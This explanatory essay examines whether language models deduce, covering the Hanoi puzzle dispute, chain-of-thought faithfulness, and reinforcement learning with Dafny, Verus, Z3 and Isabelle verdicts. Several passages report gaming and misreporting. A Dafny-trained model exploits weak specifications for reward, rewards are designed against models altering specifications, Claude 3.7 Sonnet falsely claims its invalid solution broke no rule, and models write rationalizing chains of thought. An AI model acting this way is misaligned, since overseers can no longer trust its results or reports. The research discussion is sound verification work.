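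People don't meet the first premise either, yet few would conclude that humans can't deduce. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed logically from premises. People accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

Even provers are sensitive to how a problem is written. Renaming the symbols in a verification condition or reordering its assumptions doesn't change the logic, but it can make Z3 fail on a problem it previously solved. Verification engineers call this instability, and a tool named Mariposa measures it by making these changes. Results also depend on an arbitrary time limit, so a proof that takes 61 seconds counts as a failure if the limit is one minute.

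A bad encoding can stop a prover from finding a proof, but it doesn't make a sound prover accept an invalid one, whereas a language model that gets stuck usually gives a wrong answer. This suggests a better first premise for the argument, which is that wording may affect whether a true deducer finds a proof but never leads it to accept an invalid one. Z3 meets this condition by design, but language models don't, and neither did the people in the 1983 experiment. The revised argument therefore shows that models are unreliable, which their scores already showed, but not that they lack a general rule.

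To show that a model has not learned a general rule, researchers need to find errors with a recognizable cause. The 2022 BERT experiment came close because the researchers identified a shortcut that would produce such errors, which was counting the rules. If no shortcut is identified, a drop in accuracy could also mean that the model learned a sound rule but made mistakes in applying it.

### Towers of Hanoi

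The best-known dispute over competence and performance concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

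Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but its accuracy was near zero with eight disks, which take 255. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less before answering, though they had most of their token budget left. The Apple team concluded that these models don't develop problem-solving abilities that generalize beyond a certain complexity.

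*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by Claude Opus, attributes the models' failures to the test. Models sometimes wrote that they were cutting a long list of moves short. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with a rival's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves for Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to estimate a precise success rate.

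The criticism of River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible sizes from a revised version. They replied that their models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held two, and reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The large puzzles are easier than they look because two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeatedly, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. The hardest version had five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few ways to succeed.

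The output limit does not explain the Hanoi results well. At Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within the 64,000-token budget. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50, well before the end of the list. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, and it still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

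The risk of an error on each move seems to have grown with the size of the puzzle. If 95% of the five-disk lists were right and the risk per move stayed the same, about 66% of the eight-disk lists would be right too, which doesn't match the results. Larger positions may be harder to keep track of, or the models may have seen the solutions to the small puzzles in training.

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution procedure in the prompt, and accuracy barely changed. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is fairly strong evidence against the competence defence, because the standard procedure leaves nothing to work out. The evidence is weaker for the other puzzle they tried, which involves swapping two rows of checkers. The procedure supplied for that puzzle was to try moves and backtrack from dead ends, so a model following it might have to write out a long search.

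These models could state the rule for the Tower of Hanoi but couldn't carry it out reliably by hand. Writing the program doesn't prove that they understand it, since it appears in many textbooks. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the eight-disk limit isn't evidence of what current models can do. For program verification, being able to write the program is more useful than being able to carry it out by hand, because a computer can run it.

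### Is the text before the answer reasoning?

The Hanoi dispute was mostly about conclusions. Researchers also dispute whether a model's chain of thought is reasoning at all. They call the text faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to observe, so they often look for inconsistencies. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that one sign of unfaithfulness is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and defending it with different arguments each time. If a model argues that river A is longer than river B and also that B is longer than A, at least one argument is a rationalization. Reasoning models do better on such tests than ordinary ones, but still fail some.

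In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find paths through mazes, a task in which a program can check every step. Before each path, the training data listed the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising square first. For other models, they shuffled these lists so that each maze came with the search steps for a different maze.

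| Steps shown before each path in training | Solved, mazes without loops | Solved, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Correct A* steps | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| A* steps from another maze | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Steps helped greatly, even when they described the wrong maze. The models with shuffled training data never wrote a valid search, yet they solved at least as many mazes as the models with correct data. Among the models with correct data, 97.7% of correct paths came with a fully valid search in mazes without loops, and 81.1% did in cave-like mazes. Further training that rewarded only correct paths raised the cave-maze model's success rate from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a fully valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

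In the shuffled case, the network can't have relied on the meaning of its text to work out the path. The extra tokens may have served as working space, as blank tokens can in theory. This proves that irrelevant text can raise accuracy, but not that a large commercial model's text is irrelevant, because nobody trains those models on deliberately mismatched steps.

In a position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, many of the same researchers argue more broadly that users shouldn't treat this text as a record of reasoning, even when it reads like one (Kambhampati, Valmeekam et al., 2025). They give the example of DeepSeek R1 writing "aha". A person who says this has usually had a sudden insight, but in their view nothing comparable happens in the model, whose next computation differs only in that its input is one token longer.

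In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found evidence both for and against the view that a model's written reasoning reflects its computation. They used probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss 120B. On easy questions that mostly test recall, the probes could identify the answer long before the text revealed it. Stopping early saved up to 80% of the tokens at similar accuracy, so much of the text was written after the model had settled on its answer. On hard science questions the saving was at most 30%, which suggests that more of the computation was still going on as the model wrote. Backtracking and "aha" moments occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes' prediction shifted sharply. This is evidence against the claim that such words mean nothing, although a correlation across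 responses doesn't show that the words caused the shift.

Most experiments can't separate the effect of the text's meaning from the effect of the extra computation used to write it. Turning off GPT-5.4's reasoning mode, for instance, removes both. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, proposes holding the amount of computation fixed and changing only the content of a step. On the problem about Max the cat, a researcher could replace "Max is a reptile" with "Max is a dog" partway through the text. The model is using what it wrote if its answer changes to match, and reasoning elsewhere if it doesn't. Wang thinks the existing evidence favours the view that reasoning happens mainly in the network's internal states, but calls this a working hypothesis that better-controlled experiments could overturn.

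Wang makes an exception for systems whose answers must pass through explicit steps, such as a formula sent to a solver. Proof agents are like this, because the proof assistant runs only the proof the model wrote.

### Does a solver infer?

If explicit steps and valid rules are enough for deduction, then Z3 deduces. Some philosophers ask for more, and the difficulty goes back to Lewis Carroll's short 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but it refuses to conclude that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if the first two statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees, but still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles now needs another premise linking all three statements to the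 conclusion, and then another, without end.

The usual lesson of Lewis Carroll's dialogue is that a rule of inference can't just be one more premise, because something has to apply it. Z3 avoids the Tortoise's problem because its resolution rule is code that runs, not a formula on its list of assumptions. A procedure in a language model's prompt is closer to Achilles' extra premise. The Apple team gave the models the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi as text, but the models still had to apply it.

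Acting on a rule may not be enough either. In his 2014 paper "What is inference?", the philosopher Paul Boghossian argued that a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion because of that. This condition excludes someone whose beliefs merely follow one another in a valid order, for instance because of a blow to the head. It may also bring back Carroll's regress, because if taking the premises to support the conclusion is a belief, the thinker seems to need another inference to get from that belief to the conclusion. Boghossian acknowledged the problem and suggested that following a rule may be too basic to explain in other terms. In a published reply, Crispin Wright recommended giving up the condition.

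By Boghossian's standard, Z3 probably doesn't infer anything, because it derives the empty clause without regarding anything as support for anything else. That standard therefore can't support the claim that language models fall short of theorem provers, since the provers don't meet it either. If deducing only means reliably producing valid steps by general rules, Z3 does deduce, and whether a given model does is an empirical question. Critics who apply this weaker definition to provers and Boghossian's to models are judging them by different standards.

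### Who finds the proof and who judges it

For an engineer, the reliability of conclusions matters most. Even by that standard, a model's weakness in deduction is tolerable when it finds proofs, but not when it judges them. A finder is sound if it proposes only valid proofs, and a judge is sound if it accepts only valid proofs.

| | Sound judge | Unsound judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sound finder | Vampire finds a proof and a proof checker tests it. No invalid proof gets through, and the check protects against bugs in Vampire. | A language model grades Vampire's proofs. No invalid proof gets through, but only thanks to Vampire, and the grader may reject good ones. |
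| Unsound finder | A language model writes a proof and Lean's kernel tests it. Bad attempts waste time and money, but no invalid proof gets through. | One language model writes an argument and another grades it. Invalid arguments can get through. |

AoA belongs in the lower left, since GPT-5.5 proposes steps and Isabelle checks them. AoA's failures therefore left some goals unproved but produced no false theorems, whether or not GPT-5.5 genuinely deduces.

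The lower-right case is more dangerous than you would expect from the judge's error rate, especially on hard problems. If a judge accepts every valid argument and 10% of invalid ones, the share of accepted arguments that are valid depends heavily on how often the finder produces valid arguments.

| Finder's attempts that are valid | Accepted attempts that are valid, sound judge | Accepted attempts that are valid, judge with 10% false acceptances |
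|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 100% | 52.6% |
| 1% | 100% | 9.2% |

Sampling until the judge accepts an attempt doesn't help. If only one attempt in a hundred at a problem is valid, the first accepted attempt is wrong about nine times out of ten. The error rate could be higher if the finder and the judge are similar models, since they may make the same mistakes.

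Asking a model to check its own work has the same weakness. In one of the Apple team's examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a solution to a River Crossing puzzle with two actor-agent pairs. Its third move put an actor on the far bank with another actor's agent but not their own, which the rules forbid. The model then reviewed the solution and wrote that this had never happened.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix this either. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined how models go wrong on interactive visual puzzles. In 68% of the attempts, a wrong idea about the puzzle appeared within the first two steps, and most of the later text built on it. Made-up observations appeared in 58% of the shortest quarter of attempts and 85% of the longest quarter. These rates may not apply to logic because the tasks are visual, but they are a reason not to treat length as a sign of care.

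Many arguments that matter have no formal checker, including most legal and scientific arguments and arguments that a specification matches what people want. Reading the model's chain of thought is a tempting but unreliable substitute. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who couldn't check the answers themselves were more likely to accept an answer, correct or not, when they saw the intermediate text or a summary of it. They recommend basing trust on whether users or third parties have verified the answer itself.

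Part of an answer can often be verified even when the whole can't. A program can recompute a calculation, test a claimed counterexample or run the code, and a prover can check the steps that translate cleanly into logic. People or a learned verifier then need to judge only the rest. Before relying on a learned verifier for this, users would need to know how often it accepts wrong answers on problems as hard as their own, since a low error rate on easy problems is compatible with any row of the table above.

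## Training with a prover's verdict as the reward

A tool that rejects a language model's bad proofs can also help train the model to write better ones. The model proposes a proof, a hint or a formula, the tool accepts or rejects it, and a training program adjusts the network's weights to make accepted attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. No person has to grade the attempts, so training can run at a large scale. In one of Tan's experiments, Dafny checked about 200,000 attempts.

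### How a verdict changes the model

The early systems used verdicts only to select examples. AlphaVerus (2024) translated Dafny programs into Verus and put the translations that passed verification into a model's prompt, without changing the model's weights. SAFE (2024), also built for Verus, fine-tuned a model on accepted proofs and used the failed ones to teach it to correct errors. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used Lean's verdicts as rewards in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is now the usual method.

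For each problem, GRPO has the model write a group of attempts and compares them with each other. As He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, set it out, attempt i with reward rᵢ gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the index loop. Dafny accepts two that contain the invariant i ≤ n and rejects the other six. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each accepted attempt scores 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each rejected one scores −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the two accepted attempts and lowers it in the other six.

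Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. Once an update has raised a token's probability by a set proportion, often 20%, that token stops contributing to the update. Most versions also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point.

Rare successes get the largest scores:

| Attempts accepted, out of eight | Score of each accepted attempt | Score of each rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
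| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

### Problems on which every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Tan calculates that if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of K attempts contains at least one success and one failure with probability 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K. For eight attempts, this is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1, and 8% when p is 0.01. The model therefore learns least from the hardest problems, where it has the most room to improve.

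One response is to choose problems more carefully. He et al. took most of their training problems from a set that an earlier, compute-intensive search had shown to be solvable, and updated the model only on groups with mixed results. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, also discards groups in which every attempt has the same result, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Discarding these groups saves computing power but doesn't help the model with the problems it always fails.

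A curriculum supplies problems suited to the model's current ability. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Verus programs. They labeled each problem easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how often the model currently solved it. A second model was given some of these problems with their labels and wrote new specifications at a requested difficulty. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solved 25.3% of MBPP, a collection of short programming problems, compared with 11.0% after the same training without the new problems.

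Subgoals help because a model that never proves a whole theorem may still prove one of its lemmas. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 breaks theorems into subgoals. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on filtered examples first, so that some of its early attempts succeed. Another option is to give partial credit for incomplete proofs. *VeriGate* (2026) uses scores for individual steps only when every attempt in a group has failed.

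### Correct attempts that the tool rejects

A sound verifier accepts only correct attempts, but it may reject some correct ones too. When Z3 runs out of time or returns "unknown", the attempt earns no reward even if it is correct. Suppose one of the six rejected attempts at the index loop was correct but timed out. It scores −0.58, so training makes the model less likely to produce that correct proof. With the right verdict, three attempts would have passed and this one would have scored +1.29.

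Time limits are often short because training requires so many checks. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) limited each Lean check to 15 seconds.

Some of these rejections are correct. A model that writes proof hints is supposed to produce a program that Dafny can verify in reasonable time, so a correct program with too few hints should fail. A short time limit may also train the model to write proofs that check quickly. A rejection is more clearly a mistake when a proof near the limit passes on an idle machine but fails on a busy one, or when the solver is used to check whether a formula has the right meaning.

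Wilf and colleagues avoided GRPO for this reason. They fine-tuned their model only on accepted programs, so a false rejection removed a useful example but didn't teach the model to avoid a correct program. However, the model also learned nothing from its real mistakes.

### Dafny: a pass or a graded score

Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on Dafny tasks. A verified program received full reward, and one that compiled but failed verification received a tenth of that. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model earned much of that reward by exploiting weak specifications, as did the model in *Re:Form* (2025). On a filtered set of problems, the average reward started at 0.3%, peaked at 24.7% and fell to 9.7% by the end.

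Tan then used a 30-billion-parameter model that received Dafny's error messages and had up to four attempts. It started at 5.4% and reached 31.1%. Tan's thesis summarizes the result as a rise from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is from a smaller model that had fewer attempts.

During training, the share of the model's outputs that weren't in the required JSON format fell from about 70% to 1–2%. The share that compiled rose from 5% to 67%, but the share that verified rose only from 1–2% to about 10%. The model also didn't learn to repair its proofs. Of 90 successful runs in the validation logs, 87 succeeded on the first attempt. After a failure, the model often replaced its program with almost nothing.

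Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got much better results with a more detailed reward in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. They scored each program by the weighted share of its proof obligations that the verifier could prove. For example, a search function might have to satisfy three postconditions and two array-bounds checks, with a weight of 1 for postconditions and 0.5 for bounds checks. A program that fails only one postcondition scores (2/3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 1.5, or 0.78. With a pass-or-fail reward, it would score 0, the same as a program that doesn't compile.

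Full verification adds 2 points. The list of obligations is fixed in advance, so a model can't raise its score by choosing something trivial to prove. A program that changes the specification scores below every honest attempt, and one that makes Dafny assume the result scores even lower.

Ma and colleagues tested the reward on two tasks from DafnyBench. In one, the model adds hints to a finished program, and in the other it writes both the program and the hints. It can consult the verifier for up to 20 turns. These are the results for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model:

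| Training | Hints only | Program and hints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reinforcement, pass or fail | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Reinforcement, share of obligations proved | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The graded reward made a large difference only when the model also wrote the program. Ma and colleagues attribute this to groups in which every attempt fails, since the graded reward can still rank those attempts. On the hints-only task, its 1.5-point lead over the pass-or-fail reward amounts to about two programs. All the trained scores may be slightly high, because the team chose each run's best checkpoint using the same held-out problems on which it reports scores.

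A second model, trained only to write hints, rewrites the hints in every program the first model submits, which raised the score from 88.7% to 93.5%. Smaller models gained less. A 14-billion-parameter model rose from 41.8% to 50.0% on the combined task, but it also came from an older model family and trained with four attempts per problem instead of eight. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.6% on the combined task and 95.4% on hints without this training, so the trained model's remaining weakness is mainly in writing hints.

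### Sequent-Prover: learning to write for Z3

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (*Sequent-Prover*, 2026) trained models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to answer questions using Z3. The model translates a question into a Z3 script, runs it, reads the result, and either corrects the script or answers the question. Z3 can report that the formulas are satisfiable or unsatisfiable, that it couldn't determine which, or that the script contains an error.

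Z3's verdict can't serve as the whole reward here, because a script can run without errors and still misrepresent the question. The team therefore had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, attempt each training problem several times, and classified the transcripts. The best 10,785 reached the known correct answer and contained a script that ran, used the facts of the question and wasn't trivial. The small models first learned to imitate these, then trained on pairs of good and bad transcripts with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better transcript in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Unlike in GRPO, the examples come from another model and stay fixed during training.

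The tests covered 7,254 problems from 37 collections, with four attempts at each problem:

| Model | Average accuracy | Right at least once in four | Right all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| 4B, trained | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| 9B, untrained | 94.8% | 99.4% | 85.8% |
| 9B, trained | 97.7% | 99.8% | 93.4% |
| 27B, untrained | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| 27B, trained | 99.5% | 100% | 98.6% |

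The 4B model could already solve nearly all the problems at least occasionally, and training mostly made it solve them every time. Of the 2,379 problems it had solved in one to three of four attempts before training, the trained version solved 86.7% in all four.

With training, the share of Z3 scripts that returned an error also fell from 41.3% to 19.0%, and the share that returned "unsatisfiable" rose from 12.3% to 35.3%. The rise suggests that the trained models more often proved a conclusion by refuting its negation, which is stronger evidence than showing that the conclusion is compatible with the premises.

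As in Tan's experiment, the models seem to have improved more at writing a good script than at repairing a bad one. After training, the 4B model took an average of 1.29 rounds to produce its first useful script, down from 2.00, and it called Z3 less often.

The benefit of the training came mainly from good transcripts. On five difficult collections, a 4B model that had imitated only the final answers got 12.6% of problems right in all four attempts, compared with 40.9% for one that had imitated whole transcripts. Dropping the requirements that scripts be relevant and nontrivial lowered the score only to 40.3%. Adding DPO after imitation brought the score to 43.9%, but an equal amount of further imitation brought it to 44.0%.

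### Rewarding a formula for its meaning

For some tasks, Z3 can check a formula's meaning directly because a correct formula is available for comparison. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (Koh, Noller and colleagues, 2025) asks models which inputs make a program run slowest. A simple version of the sorting algorithm QuickSort, given three values, runs slowest when they are already in order, which is written as the formula a ≤ b ≤ c. The model is given the formulas for several small input sizes and has to predict the one for a larger size.

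Z3 compares the prediction with the correct formula by searching for a case that satisfies one but not the other. If no such case exists, the formulas are equivalent. For whole numbers, x < 5 and x ≤ 4 would count as the same answer. The model earns 0.9 for an equivalent formula and 0.1 for using the required format. Koh and colleagues limited their test problems to input sizes of 30 or less so that Z3 could decide every comparison.

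GRPO with 16 attempts per problem raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 9.8% to 41.1%. The trained model beat GPT-4o, which scored 35.8%, but Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 46.6% and 69.9% without this training, and o4-mini scored 88.4%. The results don't show how often the small model had the right idea but wrote it incorrectly before training, so some of the gain may come from better syntax.

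### Counterexamples, where imitation hurt

Imitation lowered scores in the Dafny experiment but raised them in Sequent-Prover, and *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. The researchers took true theorems and removed one assumption from each to make false ones. For example, the theorem that every prime number greater than 2 is odd would become false without "greater than 2", because 2 is a counterexample. A small Python program for each statement checks that a proposed counterexample meets the remaining assumptions and breaks the conclusion. These programs aren't theorem provers, but they give the same kind of automatic verdict.

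The team first trained the model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate 1,000 correct counterexamples, then trained it with GRPO. One version of the reward gave credit only for making the conclusion false and penalized answers the checker couldn't parse. The other gave partial credit for each assumption the answer met. The team also tested whether each model could recognize 347 true theorems, using prompts in the same style as in training. The scores for true theorems and the single-attempt scores for the three trained models are averages over four training runs.

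| Model | Counterexample found | True theorem recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30% | 27% |
| After imitation | about 35% | 0% |
| Then reinforcement, partial credit | 49% | 33% |
| Then reinforcement, no partial credit | 46% | 66% |

After imitation training, the model produced a "counterexample" to every true theorem. All its training examples had been false statements, so it had never seen a case where it should decline. In 31% of its attempts on false statements, it gave an object that met the assumptions but also satisfied the conclusion, as 3 would for the claim that every prime is odd.

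Reinforcement learning reversed this, even though its training problems were also all false. Without partial credit, a wrong counterexample earned no more than declining to answer, so the model could reasonably decline when unsure. With partial credit, a wrong answer that met every assumption earned 0.35, while declining carried a penalty of 0.2.

The 66% needs some caution. The untrained model often ran out of tokens before giving a verdict, so its 27% understates its ability. A model could also score 100% on this test by declining every time, but the trained model declined only about 10% of the false statements.

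Partial credit helped in Dafny, probably because every task there has a solution, so a closer attempt is always better than none. It hurt here, probably because a claimed counterexample to a true theorem is wrong however many of the theorem's assumptions it meets.

The models also imitated different kinds of examples. Ma and colleagues used finished proofs, which don't show how to recover from an error, and Zouak and colleagues used only false statements. Sequent-Prover's transcripts included the whole exchange with Z3, including error messages and corrections.

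The Python checkers were fairly reliable. One of the researchers reviewed 101 of their acceptances and 76 of their rejections, and disagreed with two of each. *Checking the Checkers* notes that GRPO amplifies whatever a verifier accepts, including wrong answers, so even a small rate of false acceptances can matter if the model finds a pattern that produces them.

### Deduction, syntax or consistency?

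A model could gain from this training by deducing better, by making fewer syntax errors, or by more consistently using a skill it already had. Comparing pass@1 with pass@k helps identify the third kind of gain. If only consistency improves, pass@1 rises while pass@k stays about the same, because the model could already find those solutions in k attempts before this training.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@k |
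|---|---|---|
| Sequent-Prover, 4B | 85.6% → 97.0% | 97.0% → 99.8% (k = 4) |
| Verus, accepted programs for existing problems | 24.1% → 34.5% | 63.4% → 63.4% (k = 10) |
| Verus, with newly written problems added | 24.1% → 65.6% | 63.4% → 80.1% (k = 10) |
| Counterexamples, imitation | 30% → 35% | 49% → 64% (k = 8) |
| Counterexamples, reinforcement after imitation | 35% → 50% | 64% → 67% (k = 8) |

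In the second row, from Wilf and colleagues, almost all of the gain is in consistency. Adding new problems also raised pass@10, so that model probably learned to solve problems it couldn't before. However, both Verus rows start from a model that read 50 examples in its prompt, and the trained models practised on the test specifications, without seeing human solutions. The counterexample results come from one training run without partial credit. They are surprising because imitation widened the range of problems the model could solve, and reinforcement then made it more reliable on them.

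Sequent-Prover's pass@4 is less informative because many of its questions are multiple choice. Someone guessing between two options would get at least one of four attempts right 94% of the time. A comparison on 180 problems is somewhat better evidence of new ability. The trained 4B model solved 94.8% within four attempts, while the untrained one solved 91.1% within 16.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of proofs a model finds. He et al. trained a Lean model with GRPO and tested it with up to 512 attempts per theorem. The trained model proved more theorems than the original with up to 16 attempts, but fewer with large numbers of attempts. GRPO had mostly reinforced proofs that were already likely, and almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct ones. Those rare proofs matter when a checker can pick out one valid proof among hundreds of attempts.

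Their remedy reduces the reward for a correct proof if the model was already likely to write it. With 32 attempts per problem, the original model solved 7,707 of 9,600 training problems, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version trained with the new reward solved 8,065.

Better syntax explains a good part of the other gains. Tan's model learned to avoid JSON and compilation errors long before it proved much more, and Sequent-Prover's 4B model halved its rate of Z3 errors. Zouak and colleagues' model wasn't trained on MATH-500, yet its score there rose from 13% to 65%, largely because the untrained model hadn't put its answers in the required format. On GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems where format wasn't an obstacle, imitation made no difference and reinforcement raised the score from 83% to 88%.

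Tests on unfamiliar tasks can show whether a model learned more than how to do well on one benchmark. ProofWriter wasn't in Sequent-Prover's training data, but the share of ProofWriter problems that the 4B model got right all four times rose from 7.4% to 92.6%. This shows that the skill carries over to new questions. It doesn't show whether the skill carries over to new tools, because the task still used Z3 and the same script language.

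Ma and colleagues also tested their Dafny-trained model on Verus, a tool it had not been trained on. Training on Dafny raised the model's success rate at writing verified Verus programs from 17.2% to 36.6%. When the model had only to add hints to finished programs, the rate rose only from 9.5% to 13.1%. Most of the transferred skill may therefore have been in working with a verifier or writing code that is easy to verify, with comparatively little in finding invariants.

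## Training with individual proof steps

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a rejected proof the same negative score. If a 100-step proof fails because of one bad step, training also makes the 99 good steps less likely. Their probability can recover over time because good steps also appear in accepted proofs, but hard problems yield few accepted proofs.

A process reward model is a learned verifier that scores each step of a solution separately. It is usually a language model fine-tuned on solutions in which every step is labeled "correct" or "incorrect". Developers can use its scores to reward another model during training or to help choose the best of several finished solutions.

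### A three-step example

Suppose a model tries to prove D from the premises A, "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if C then D", and its second step cites the wrong rule.

| Step | Label y | Verifier's score r | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. B, from A and "if A then B" | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 2. C, from B and "if A then B" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 3. D, from C and "if C then D" | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The score r is the probability the verifier gives to "correct". Training adjusts the verifier to reduce the cross-entropy loss, summed over the steps:

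loss = −Σ [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Only the first term applies to a correct step, so the loss falls as r approaches 1, while only the second applies to an incorrect step, so the loss falls as r approaches 0. The invalid step accounts for almost three quarters of the total loss here. If training lowers its score from 0.6 to 0.1, its loss drops from 0.92 to 0.11.

The main difficulty is labeling the steps. People can do it, as they did for PRM800K, a large collection of labeled steps from maths solutions, but this is expensive and people often disagree. The usual automatic method is sampling. As *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it, a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the right final answer.

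Sampling would probably mislabel step 2. C does follow from the premises, so a model that continues from there will usually reach D. If seven of eight continuations reach D, the invalid step gets a label of 0.875. The method measures how likely a solution is to reach the correct conclusion, whether or not the step is justified.

### FoVer: labels from Z3 and Isabelle

FoVer gets its labels from formal tools. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, had two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write step-by-step solutions to logic problems in symbols. Z3 then tested each step separately. For step 2 above, it would check whether B, "if A then B" and "not C" can all be true together. They can, so the step is invalid.

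For the second kind of problem, Qwen turned school arithmetic word problems into Isabelle statements and tried to prove them. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so the team checked one step at a time and marked every other step "sorry", a keyword that makes Isabelle accept a statement without proof. Each check took about three seconds, while Z3 labeled all the logic steps in under ten minutes.

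The resulting collection has 40,000 steps, half from each tool, and half of them are incorrect. In one incorrect step, Qwen replaced 2010 − 2022 + 2005 with 83, and Isabelle rejected it. The expression was meant to help calculate someone's age, so Qwen had evidently mistranslated the word problem too. The label is still correct, because it records only whether the step follows from the formal assumptions.

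Checking each proof step in isolation means assuming the earlier steps are correct, so an argument that assumes its own conclusion can pass every check. The team left out logic problems that involve temporary assumptions, including proofs by contradiction.

Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on these labels and tested them as verifiers on 12 benchmarks in ordinary language. For each question, a model wrote seven solutions, and the verifier chose the one whose weakest step had the highest score. On the six benchmarks that cover logic and maths, as the training data does, fine-tuning the Llama verifier raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.6% on logic and from 53.0% to 54.7% on maths. Fine-tuning the Qwen verifier raised it from 54.2% to 56.6% on logic and from 64.8% to 66.2% on maths.

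The other six benchmarks are further from the training data. They include deciding whether one sentence implies another, non-mathematical exam questions, and puzzles about timetables or swapped objects. These are averages over the six:

| Source of the verifier's step labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 62.4% | 64.0% |
| People (PRM800K) | – | 62.7% |
| Sampling | 63.9% and 65.1% (two collections) | 62.7% |
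| Sampling and a stronger model's judgments | – | 63.7% |
| Z3 and Isabelle (FoVer) | 67.7% | 64.9% |

FoVer came first in both columns, but differences other than the labels could explain this. The rival verifiers had trained on maths or code, often on solutions from different models, and the names of two of the Qwen verifiers suggest they started from a maths-specialized version. FoVer's lead over the untrained Qwen model was also small, at 0.9 points, or about 13 questions out of 1,500.

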